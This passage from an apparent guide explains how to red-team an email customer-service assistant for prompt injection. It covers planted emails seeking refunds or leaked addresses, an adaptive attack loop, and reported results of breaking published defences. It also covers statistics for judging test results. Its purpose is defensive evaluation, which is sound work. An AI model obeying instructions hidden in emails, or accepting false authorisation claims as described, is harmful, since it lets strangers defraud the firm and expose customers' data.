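PyRIT would be a good choice for producing and sending the emails, with scenarios modelled on AgentDojo's. It doesn't come with a connection to this vendor's mailbox, so a programmer would have to write one. AppSecSanta reports that PyRIT can work with custom web connections and with products that run in a browser, which should make this manageable. Inspect could do the same job, and would be better for a tester who already has a list of attacks and mainly wants careful records. PyRIT is better here because its converters and attacking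 models can vary the emails, as a real fraudster would.

The scenarios could combine ten types of customer message, ten ways of hiding an instruction and the two goals, which makes 200. The tester would run them on the vendor's staging copy. After every email, a short program would check the refund records and search outgoing messages for the invented customers' addresses. Because these customers exist only in the test data, finding one of their addresses in a reply to a stranger is clear evidence of a leak. The tester should also include some ordinary emails to see whether the assistant still does its job.

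Checking the records is much safer than asking a language model whether each reply looks bad. In its weaker test, AVISE's judge wrongly flagged 44 of 206 harmless conversations, or 21%. Suppose the vendor's claim is true and the attacks break exactly two of the 200 scenarios. At the same error rate, a judge would wrongly count about 42 more scenarios as failures, making the vendor's claim look false.

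garak is worth an afternoon at the start if the vendor offers a suitable connection. Help Net Security's *Garak* (2025) reports that it can test most systems accessible through REST, a common way for programs to exchange requests over the web. Most of garak's probes act as a user typing to a model, so a clean scan would say little about planted emails. A bad scan would be more useful, since it might suggest which disguises to try in the main test. AgentDojo's published tests could similarly give early warning about the underlying model, if the vendor will say which one it uses, but they wouldn't include the vendor's filters or refund tool.

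If nobody at the firm can program, a small manual test is better than a large one with the wrong tool. An employee could send 100 planted emails over a few days and record the results in a spreadsheet. This would test the right product in the right way, though it wouldn't settle a claim about 200 scenarios.

ART would be the wrong tool, although it is well established and a vendor could truthfully name it on a sales sheet. Its main attacks make tiny changes to pixels, which has no equivalent for the words of an email. The attacks are also designed to make a model assign the wrong label, whereas the firm is worried about it taking a wrong action. To use ART's gradient attacks, the tester would need access to the internals of a language model that the vendor may only rent. Even with that access, the score wouldn't show whether a stranger can get a refund by email.

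This would change if the vendor added a feature that decides from customers' photographs whether their goods arrived broken. A fraudster could then photograph an intact teapot and alter the picture until the classifier classified the teapot as broken. ART or AutoAttack could test that classifier, but the firm would still need the planted emails to test everything else.

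## Fixed attack lists and adaptive attacks

Many of garak's probes and all of AgentDojo's published attacks are fixed, meaning they were written before the test and the software sends them unchanged whatever the product replies. A fixed list takes few resources to run and gives every product the same test, but a product can pass it and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

One reason is that people write attacks that work on current models, and later models often resist them without extra protection. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, reports that a fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. A vendor could put a useless filter in front of that model and truthfully advertise that 99.7% of the attacks failed with its product in place.

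The developer may also have trained the model on the list. This stops attackers who copy their attacks from public sources. But a fraudster whose copied attack fails can reword it, and the score doesn't measure whether the reworded attack would work. To measure that, testers need to use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the particular defence they face.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

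Researchers first learned this from image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year. The defences' inventors claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, the fault that Auto-ART looks for. The researchers worked around the masking and broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's inventors had set for the attacker. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences when each was used on its own.

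The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. Under the new attacks, the better one still classified 47% of the images correctly, and the attacks did not contradict its inventors' claims.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 of the newer defences they tested. They reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Its inventors had stopped their attacks after 20 to 40 steps and hadn't repeated them from new starting points. Another defence, reported to detect 71.4% of altered images, detected none under an attack designed for it.

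A third classifier relied on random sampling and mislabelled even an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't use their results to estimate what share of all defences would fail. They reported results for every defence they picked. The inventors of 12 agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply. The researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. That conclusion seems a little strong given AutoAttack's record, though Talluri notes that newer attacks have since changed the order of models in rankings that use a fixed set of attacks.

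Image defences have improved only slowly since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still effective, but that it works poorly on large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. Some defences come with a mathematical proof, but it usually covers only the smallest of the changes that a person wouldn't notice.

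### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Defences for language models then repeated much of this history. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The title refers to the attacker's main advantage, which is choosing how to get round a defence after the defender has committed to it.

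The 12 defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that try to recognise attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

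The researchers used four families of attack and chose whichever they thought most likely to work on each defence. The first was the gradient attack, applied here to words instead of pixels. The second was reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model gets a reward for success and gradually learns to write better attacks. The third was search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. The fourth was human attack, with more than 500 people taking part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

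Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. For Spotlighting, the rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones.

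Those Spotlighting figures depend a good deal on the model underneath. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. This table gives success rates for six of the defences on two ordinary models, using a sample of 80 AgentDojo scenarios:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
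|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even without a defence, so those attacks couldn't show whether a defence helped. Under the search, PromptGuard made no difference on that model, while Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The paper's summary figure for Spotlighting, above 95%, leaves out this improvement. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard did fairly well on both models, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

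People did better still. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But that result combines the efforts of hundreds of people. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual attempts failed. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 0.4% worked against it with MELON. MELON is broken by the paper's standard, but it made the attacker's job much harder.

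### How far those results reach

The researchers mostly tested each defence alone, and a careful vendor would combine several. But combining defences doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The model trained with MetaSecAlign still failed in 64% of scenarios when PIGuard was added.

They also allowed plenty of computing, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much computing that took. The search was often quick, though. The median successful attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 13 and 46 tries, depending on the defence. A more serious difference from real life is that the attackers could see more than a fraudster who emails the mail-order firm and sees only the replies. The search received the filters' confidence scores, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked.

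The rates don't give a fair ranking of the 12 defences, because the researchers kept each inventor's own benchmark where they could and used different attacks. They also left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, a design that would have stopped most of the test attacks. Such defences suit fewer jobs, because an agent often has to read an email before it can know what to do about it.

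### Results from 2026

In most later tests, adaptive attacks succeeded where fixed ones failed, but there is at least one clear exception. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Of the nine defences tested, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The mail-order vendor could similarly block any reply that contains an address belonging to someone other than the recipient. This approach works when a programmer can state exactly what must not get out, but a rule that recognises an undeserved refund would be much harder to write.

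How much adaptation raises an attack's success rate depends on who or what adapts it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found success rates of up to 50.0% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below those Nasr and colleagues reported. *PISmith* (2026) tested a smaller MetaSecAlign model on 13 benchmarks. Three search methods succeeded on average 11%, 16% and 21% of the time with a single try. An older attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 48% of the time, and PISmith's own attacker did better.

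The strongest evidence that the choice of attacker matters is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November. The researchers note that under 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models. They then built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker wants something harmless but irrelevant, such as logging a health reading while the user is booking a tutor. Because these goals are harmless, a model can't pass the test just by recognising a crime and has to ignore instructions from third parties.

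Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked on each scenario in teams of two, sharing notes and a total of 320 tries. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries when the attacker was one of three smaller Gemini models. When the attacker was a copy of Argon, it resisted every attack in 87 scenarios through 150 tries and in 66 through all 320. Three leading open-weight models each resisted every attack in only one scenario.

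The same product can go from a perfect score to a mediocre one because somebody used a better attacker. A clean result also becomes weaker evidence each time a stronger model comes out, so testers should report which model they attacked with. The 34% failure rate does not predict how often products built on Argon will fail, because the researchers had switched off Google's filters outside the model, and a model is probably less likely to flag a health reading than a theft. A smaller experiment used malicious goals and a weaker attacker, and kept those filters on. There, the method broke an older Gemini model in six of 80 scenarios, with 25 tries at each.

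### The adaptive loop

Nearly all these attacks follow the same loop of proposing, testing, scoring and revising. For the mail-order assistant, a language model would write a few planted emails and the software would send them to the staging copy. A program would then check what the assistant did and score each email. The language model would use the emails, replies and scores to write new versions of the best emails.

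The score matters most, because if it records only success or failure and every attempt fails at first, the software can't identify which emails came closest. Kurakin and colleagues gave an attempt 0.4 points out of 1 for getting the agent to use the tool the attacker wanted, and the rest for getting the details right. If the attack seeks a refund, the tester could give some credit when the assistant looks up the order and more when it prepares a payment.

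Partial credit is only for steering the search, and the tester shouldn't count it as success. In one case in *GreyZone* (2026), a testing tool used the application's error messages to improve its request for a password but never got the password. In another, the agent refused at first, then accepted a false claim of authorisation and gave away confidential notes. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed the leak.

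Attacking software can also learn to raise its score without beating the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, but the higher score was not evidence about the defence's strength. The researchers therefore checked every success by hand.

The attack loop should be able to reuse approaches that worked in earlier scenarios. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any saved approaches, Gemini still resisted in 35 of 100 scenarios after 150 tries. When Argon could save each successful approach and use it in later scenarios, the number fell to five. Real attackers would reuse what worked, so a tester who starts from scratch in every scenario will make the assistant look safer than it is.

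### Setting a budget and knowing when to stop

The firm's rewritten claim allows the attacker a week, £200 and 20 emails per scenario. Whether 20 emails is a fair test depends on the product. With Spotlighting in place, half of the successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 14 tries or fewer, so a test limited to 20 tries would have found most of them. On GPT-5 Mini the median was about 74 tries, so the same test would have missed more than half.

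The limit of 20 tries also makes sense only if the fraudster has nowhere to practise. If anyone can subscribe to the assistant for £50 a month, the fraudster can rehearse on his own account and send the firm only the email that works. The tester should ask the vendor who can sign up. If anyone can, she could pick 20 of the 200 scenarios and allow 200 tries at each, which adds 4,000 emails. She could then report the results for 20 tries and 200 tries separately.

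The attack budget should also specify the attacker's skill. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Few people who want a £50 refund have that expertise, but a robustness claim that covers organised criminals needs to be tested by someone who does.

For each scenario, the tester should stop at the first confirmed success or when the tries run out. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a rule that requires less testing, which is to stop looking for a type of flaw once the tool has confirmed one example. That works well for a developer with a list of things to fix, but not for the firm, which needs to know how many of the 200 scenarios fail.

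Recording the try on which each scenario first failed also helps. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) recommends using a test to measure the time to an attack's first success within a budget, and plotting the share of successes as the effort grows. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, more tries would probably find more failures. Argon's curve was still rising, with failures in 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and in 21 more in the next 170. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries.

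A flat attack-success curve is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the software may have stopped finding new attacks. People broke all the scenarios that the automated search had failed to break.

The tester should fix these limits in advance. If she extends the test because the result seems too good, or cuts it short because she has made her point, she should also report the result at the original budget.

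### Fixed list, then search, then people

Testers should try a fixed list of attacks first, because it takes little effort once the software can send emails. Running the list on a system with known weaknesses also gives an early check that the set-up works. A fixed list can also find weaknesses that an adaptive search misses. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack did better than the adaptive one against some weak defences, partly because the adaptive attack wasn't allowed to repeat the fixed one.

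Suppose the fixed list breaks one of the firm's 200 scenarios. The claim allows two, so the result is consistent with it, but the firm has learned only that the assistant resists old attacks. If the list breaks 30, the claim is already very doubtful. The tester can tell the vendor at once and save the remaining money for testing the repaired version.

The automated search then works on the 199 scenarios that survived. If it breaks 12 more, the total is 13 and the verdict changes from a pass to a probable failure. If it breaks none, the firm can say the assistant withstood one attacking model for 20 tries per scenario. That is a much better result than passing the fixed list, and it would be better still if the attacker were one of the strongest models.

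Skilled people are usually the most expensive part of testing, so they should spend their time where the software failed. They should see the logs of its best attempts and, if the vendor agrees, a description of the defences. The description can help a lot. Against the MELON defence on one open model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

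If a human tester breaks several more scenarios, the firm knows that the automated result overstated the assistant's robustness, and that the assistant may be safe from casual fraudsters but not from a skilled one. It is harder to interpret a tester's failure to break any. Two of the three competitors who tried all 29 scenarios did worse than the search, so a single tester who finds nothing may simply lack skill. Before hiring a tester, the firm should ask what similar products they have broken.

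## Counting failures: sample size, judge error and margins of error

Suppose the mail-order firm's tester sends 300 planted emails and none of them works. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but that doesn't prove the assistant can't be fooled. She needs to work out the highest true rate at which 300 failures in a row would still be reasonably likely.

### When no attack succeeds

If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would resist every one of 100 attacks about 37% of the time, and every one of 300 attacks only 4.9% of the time. A clean result from 100 emails is therefore weak evidence for the vendor's claim.

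By convention, a tester rules out a failure rate at 95% confidence if a product with that rate would produce a result at least this good less than 5% of the time. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials with no failures to rule out a rate of 1%. After *n* trials with no failures, the highest rate that the tester can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This upper bound is 0.57% for 520 trials and 0.14% for 2,100. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the bound closely enough for mental arithmetic.

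Requiring 299 attacks without a failure protects the buyer from a bad product, but it also rejects many good ones. An assistant that fails on 0.2% of attacks, a fifth of the advertised rate, would pass only 55% of the time. A tester who can run more attacks can allow for a failure or two. One failure in 473 attacks also rules out a 1% rate, as do two in 628. She has to choose the plan before she starts, because adding attacks after each disappointing result gives the product extra chances to pass.

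### When some attacks succeed

Many researchers calculate a margin of error as 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of trials. If 20 trials produce no successes, *r* is zero and so is the margin, which wrongly implies that the product is perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is also inaccurate in less extreme cases. They simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions per test, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests contained it less often.

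The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the exact probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count as low as the tester's, or lower, would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a count as high as hers, or higher, would happen only 2.5% of the time.

The vendor's 99% block rate has a margin of error too. If it came from a test in which 10 of 1,000 independent attacks succeeded, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the attack success rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the vendor's data would be consistent with a product that blocks only 98.2% of attacks.

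Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one because Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. That seems a fair criticism for routine research, but some extra caution is reasonable for a tester who may accuse a vendor of making a false claim. Free software calculates all three intervals in a few lines of code.

### The verdict on the 99% claim

Suppose the tester makes 300 independent attacks, one email each, and the vendor claims that 1% get through. If the claim is true, she should expect three successes, but she will often see more by chance. The chance of six or more is about 8.3%, and the chance of seven or more is about 3.3%. She would therefore need at least seven successes to reject the claim at the usual 5% level.

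This is a one-sided test because the firm has no complaint if the assistant is better than advertised. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for seven successes in 300 is 0.9% to 4.7%. Because it just includes 1%, a vendor could cite it as evidence that the claim held. The tester can prevent that argument by writing down the threshold of seven, and the reason for it, before the first email.

Six successful attacks don't show that the claim is true either. An assistant that fails on 2% of attacks, twice the advertised rate, would have six or fewer failures in 300 attacks about 61% of the time. One that fails on 3% would do so about 20% of the time. If one to six attacks succeed, the tester should report that the result neither contradicts nor confirms the claim, and give the interval.

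The conclusion can change with the definition of a prompt injection, even if the test data stay the same. By the same arithmetic, five successes in 100 attacks would be strong evidence against a 1% rate, since the chance of five or more at that rate is only 0.3%. If the vendor successfully argues that two of the five weren't prompt injections, the remaining three are no longer strong evidence, because the chance of three or more is 7.9%.

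### Related attacks count for less

All these calculations assume independent attacks, and test sets rarely contain them, because people usually reword a small number of tricks many times.

The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attacks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. A ρ of 0 means that results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and a ρ of 1 means that the attacks in a group all succeed or fail together. For 500 attack prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The average result from those 500 prompts has the same variance as the average from about 147 independent prompts (500/3.4).

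Real test sets can be worse than this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on Anthropic's models using tests of general ability. One test asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its margin of error was about three times as wide after he accounted for shared passages. The margin almost doubled in another test, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. It grew by only 10% in a third, so testers have to estimate the correlation from their own results. The free Python library presented in *evalci* (2026) does these calculations using established statistical methods.

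Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting the 147 straight into the formula for a clean result, because the exact method needs a whole number of independent trials and the 147 only describes variance. Doing so would give an upper bound of 2.0%. She recommends a model such as the beta-binomial, which gives each group its own failure rate. With a correlation of 0.1, that model gives an upper bound of about 1.2% for zero successes in 500 prompts, compared with 0.6% if the prompts are treated as independent.

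Grouping also affects whether the results contradict the vendor's claim. Suppose the 300 attacks are 12 tricks, each worded 25 ways, again with a correlation of 0.1. Under the same model, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would let seven or more attacks succeed about 13% of the time, because one good trick can succeed in several wordings. The tester would need ten successes to contradict the claim.

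Repeating an identical attack creates the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic took five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore calculate the rate per response, which is more useful because users receive responses.

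Repeating each attack still helps a little. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few tries at each attack, a tester learns more by writing new attacks.

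Kaur says a whole campaign of adaptive attacks counts as one trial. Someone who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with nothing carried over. The firm's larger test, with up to 20 emails in each of 200 scenarios, therefore has at most 200 trials, although it involves up to 4,000 emails.

Read literally, the rewritten claim allows two broken scenarios out of those 200, so three would contradict it. But the firm mostly cares about scenarios that a fraudster might invent, and the 200 are only a sample of those. To contradict that wider claim, the tester would need six broken scenarios, since five or more would occur 5.2% of the time at a true rate of 1%. The test couldn't establish the wider claim, because even with no broken scenarios, the upper bound on the true rate would be 1.5%.

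The scenarios aren't fully independent, because they share ten ways of hiding an instruction. If the attacking program reuses attacks that worked, the results become even less independent. The tester should therefore report the number of broken scenarios for each way of hiding an instruction, so readers can see whether one method caused most of the failures.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

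A program can check the records for refunds and leaked addresses, so the count should be nearly right. But if the firm also wants to know whether a customer can talk the assistant into promising something the firm doesn't offer, a person, or more often a language model, has to judge the replies.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the judge flags 3% of replies, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the estimated true rate is

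(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1%.

In a test of 1,000 attacks, that means about 11 real successes. The judge correctly flags ten of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 989 replies, so two-thirds of the successes it reports are false alarms. The formula comes from medical screening, where tests for rare diseases also produce many false alarms.

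The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 99%, the same 3% implies a true rate of 2.2%, and at 97% it implies that no attack worked. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors, which she can do by having people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they find 100 failed attacks and the judge flagged two of them, its estimated specificity is 98%. If they find 100 real successes and the judge flagged 90 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%.

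A random sample of 200 replies would contain only about two real successes, so she has to find more elsewhere, perhaps by running the same attacks with the filters off. Those replies should resemble the ones in the main test, because a judge's errors can depend on style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise by 24 percentage points the share of harmful replies that a judge missed.

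The labelled sample has its own margin of error, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a formula for an interval that includes it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With 1,000 attacks and 100 hand-labelled replies of each kind, the interval around the 1.1% runs from zero to about 4%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the specificity precisely. They suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then using the remaining effort on whichever kind would narrow the interval more, which here would be the failed attacks.

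When successes are this rare, the easiest remedy is to read every reply that the judge flags. Reading 30 replies takes about an hour and removes the false alarms. If ten are real successes and the judge's sensitivity is about 90%, the tester can estimate that the judge missed about one more.

A tester who can't do this has to change the threshold instead. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the claimed rate into the rate an imperfect judge should report. With the error rates above, a product that fails on exactly 1% of attacks should have a reported failure rate of 2.88%. A tester who ran 300 attacks with this judge and kept the threshold at seven would wrongly condemn that product about 76% of the time.

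Their method can also test whether the true rate is below 1%, with an extra margin for uncertainty about the judge. Showing this with 1,000 attacks and the same 200 labelled replies would require the judge to flag at most about 0.4% of replies, which is practically impossible if it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, where a cheap judge and a small labelled sample are much more useful.

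Giving an attacker more tries also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, then about a third of scenarios with 20 harmless replies will contain at least one false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the same problem in published research. For that study, people labelled 6,642 replies from attacks on four open models. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the four safety judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. An attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request benefited especially from their false alarms.

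The comparison to a coin toss somewhat understates the judges' accuracy. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the set left out the obvious refusals that judges get right. For the same reason, the study can't show how many successful attacks that first judge missed. The study is still good evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies doesn't carry over to replies produced under attack.

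### What each sample size can support

Kaur extends the arithmetic for a clean result to a range of failure rates. Her paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research lab. She acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that its core dates from 1983, which makes it easy for anyone with a calculator to check. This table gives the number of independent trials, all without a failure, that each claim requires:

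| Claim | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rate is below some calculated bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The result doubles the odds that the product is the safer one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A product with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result raises those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
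| The result raises those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare a product that has the stated failure rate with one that fails half as often. For example, 458 clean trials are ten times as likely from a product that fails on 0.5% of attacks as from one that fails on 1%. How far the odds need to move depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe product 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the number of clean trials in the last row.

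Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight public test sets, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed at a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. She concludes that current public test sets are large enough for common failures but too small for rare ones by "several orders of magnitude". That is a bit strong for the rates in the table, since the largest set is too small by a factor of about 14 at 0.01% and 143 at 0.001%. Still, nobody is likely to close even those gaps by writing more prompts, and she thinks developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest and most serious failures.

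One of her less expected results is that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a failure. A product that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520, so zero failures would be surprising, and even a single failure suggests that the true rate is lower. At a failure rate of 0.01%, almost any product would have no failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is much stronger evidence than none.

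The comparison with public test sets is rougher than the table. Kaur used only each set's size and assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them. One of the eight sets contains safe prompts, to check whether models refuse too much, and another is multiple-choice. Many of the sets also contain groups of similar prompts, so their real capacity is smaller than she assumes in the main comparison.

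A larger sample also can't fix a test made of the wrong attacks. Zero failures on one collection of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for another. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known sets resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Those messages came from ordinary use, though, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. The 299 emails would support a claim about emails like the ones the tester wrote, if her attacks were good enough to beat a weak product.

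### Comparing two products

If the firm is choosing between two assistants, it may want to know whether one fails half as often as the other. Kaur calculates that a tester would need 3,679 prompts per product to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With two common test sets, which have 520 and 400 prompts, the chance would be only 23% and 19%, respectively.

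With 300 attacks on each product, the tester should expect three successes against one and one or two against the other. Luck could easily reverse that order. The number required is roughly

6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and 6.18 comes from the chosen levels of 5% and 80%. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap between two products roughly quadruples the number of attacks needed. With 3,679 attacks on each, the expected counts are 37 and 18, which are far enough apart to distinguish most of the time.

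Comparing 3,679 attacks with 299 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a good product can easily fail the 299-attack test. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% would get through all 299 attacks without a failure only 22% of the time. The tester would need roughly 2,000 attacks to have an 80% chance of showing that this assistant's rate is below 1%. Comparing two products takes nearly twice that many attacks for each product, because chance affects both failure counts, whereas a test of one product compares a single count with a fixed limit.

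Sending the same attacks to both products reduces the number of attacks needed to compare them. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, and if both products face the same ones, that variation partly cancels out when the tester compares results attack by attack. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third without adding attacks. Using the same attacks is harder when they are adaptive, because they soon become different for each product.

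Judge error can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail on half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses more successful attacks on one system and wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on the other, so the expected measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the tester more confident that the systems differ.

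The firm's tester should label a separate sample of replies for each assistant, because using one sample to correct both scores can reverse their ranking. Fiedler (2026) shows this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He used language models to judge two other models' answers to biology questions, and the judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. When he corrected both scores with a single labelled sample, one comparison indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. Alternatively, the tester could read all the flagged replies from both assistants and check a sample of the rest.

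## Checking that the test itself worked

Suppose none of the tester's 300 planted emails succeeds. Before she reports that the assistant probably fails less than 1% of the time, she needs to rule out other explanations. A spam filter may have discarded the emails, the refund tool on the staging copy may have been broken, or the attacks may have been too weak to fool any assistant. A high success count can also be misleading, for example if the attacking software wrote refunds into the records itself.

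### Attacks too weak to find anything

To catch a weak attack, the tester needs a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable. If the attacks also fail on the control, their failure on the vendor's product is very weak evidence that the product is robust. The vendor might supply a second staging copy with the filters off, or the tester could build a rough assistant from an older open model and a dummy refund tool.

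The control shouldn't be too easy to attack. An assistant told to obey every email will give a refund in response to even the clumsiest attack, so testing it can confirm that the emails arrive and that the checking program detects refunds, but not that the attacks are any good. To test the attacks, she needs a control with roughly the weaknesses she fears in the real product. She should also send some emails that ask for nothing improper, to check that the program doesn't record attacks that never happened.

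Kaur offers a way to calculate what a clean result is worth. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a whole campaign of attacks succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The evidence from one clean campaign, in bits, is

log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)],

where each bit doubles the odds that the system is acceptable.

If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable system (90%) as with an unsafe one (10%). That is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. A buyer who started with even odds should now be 90% confident that it is.

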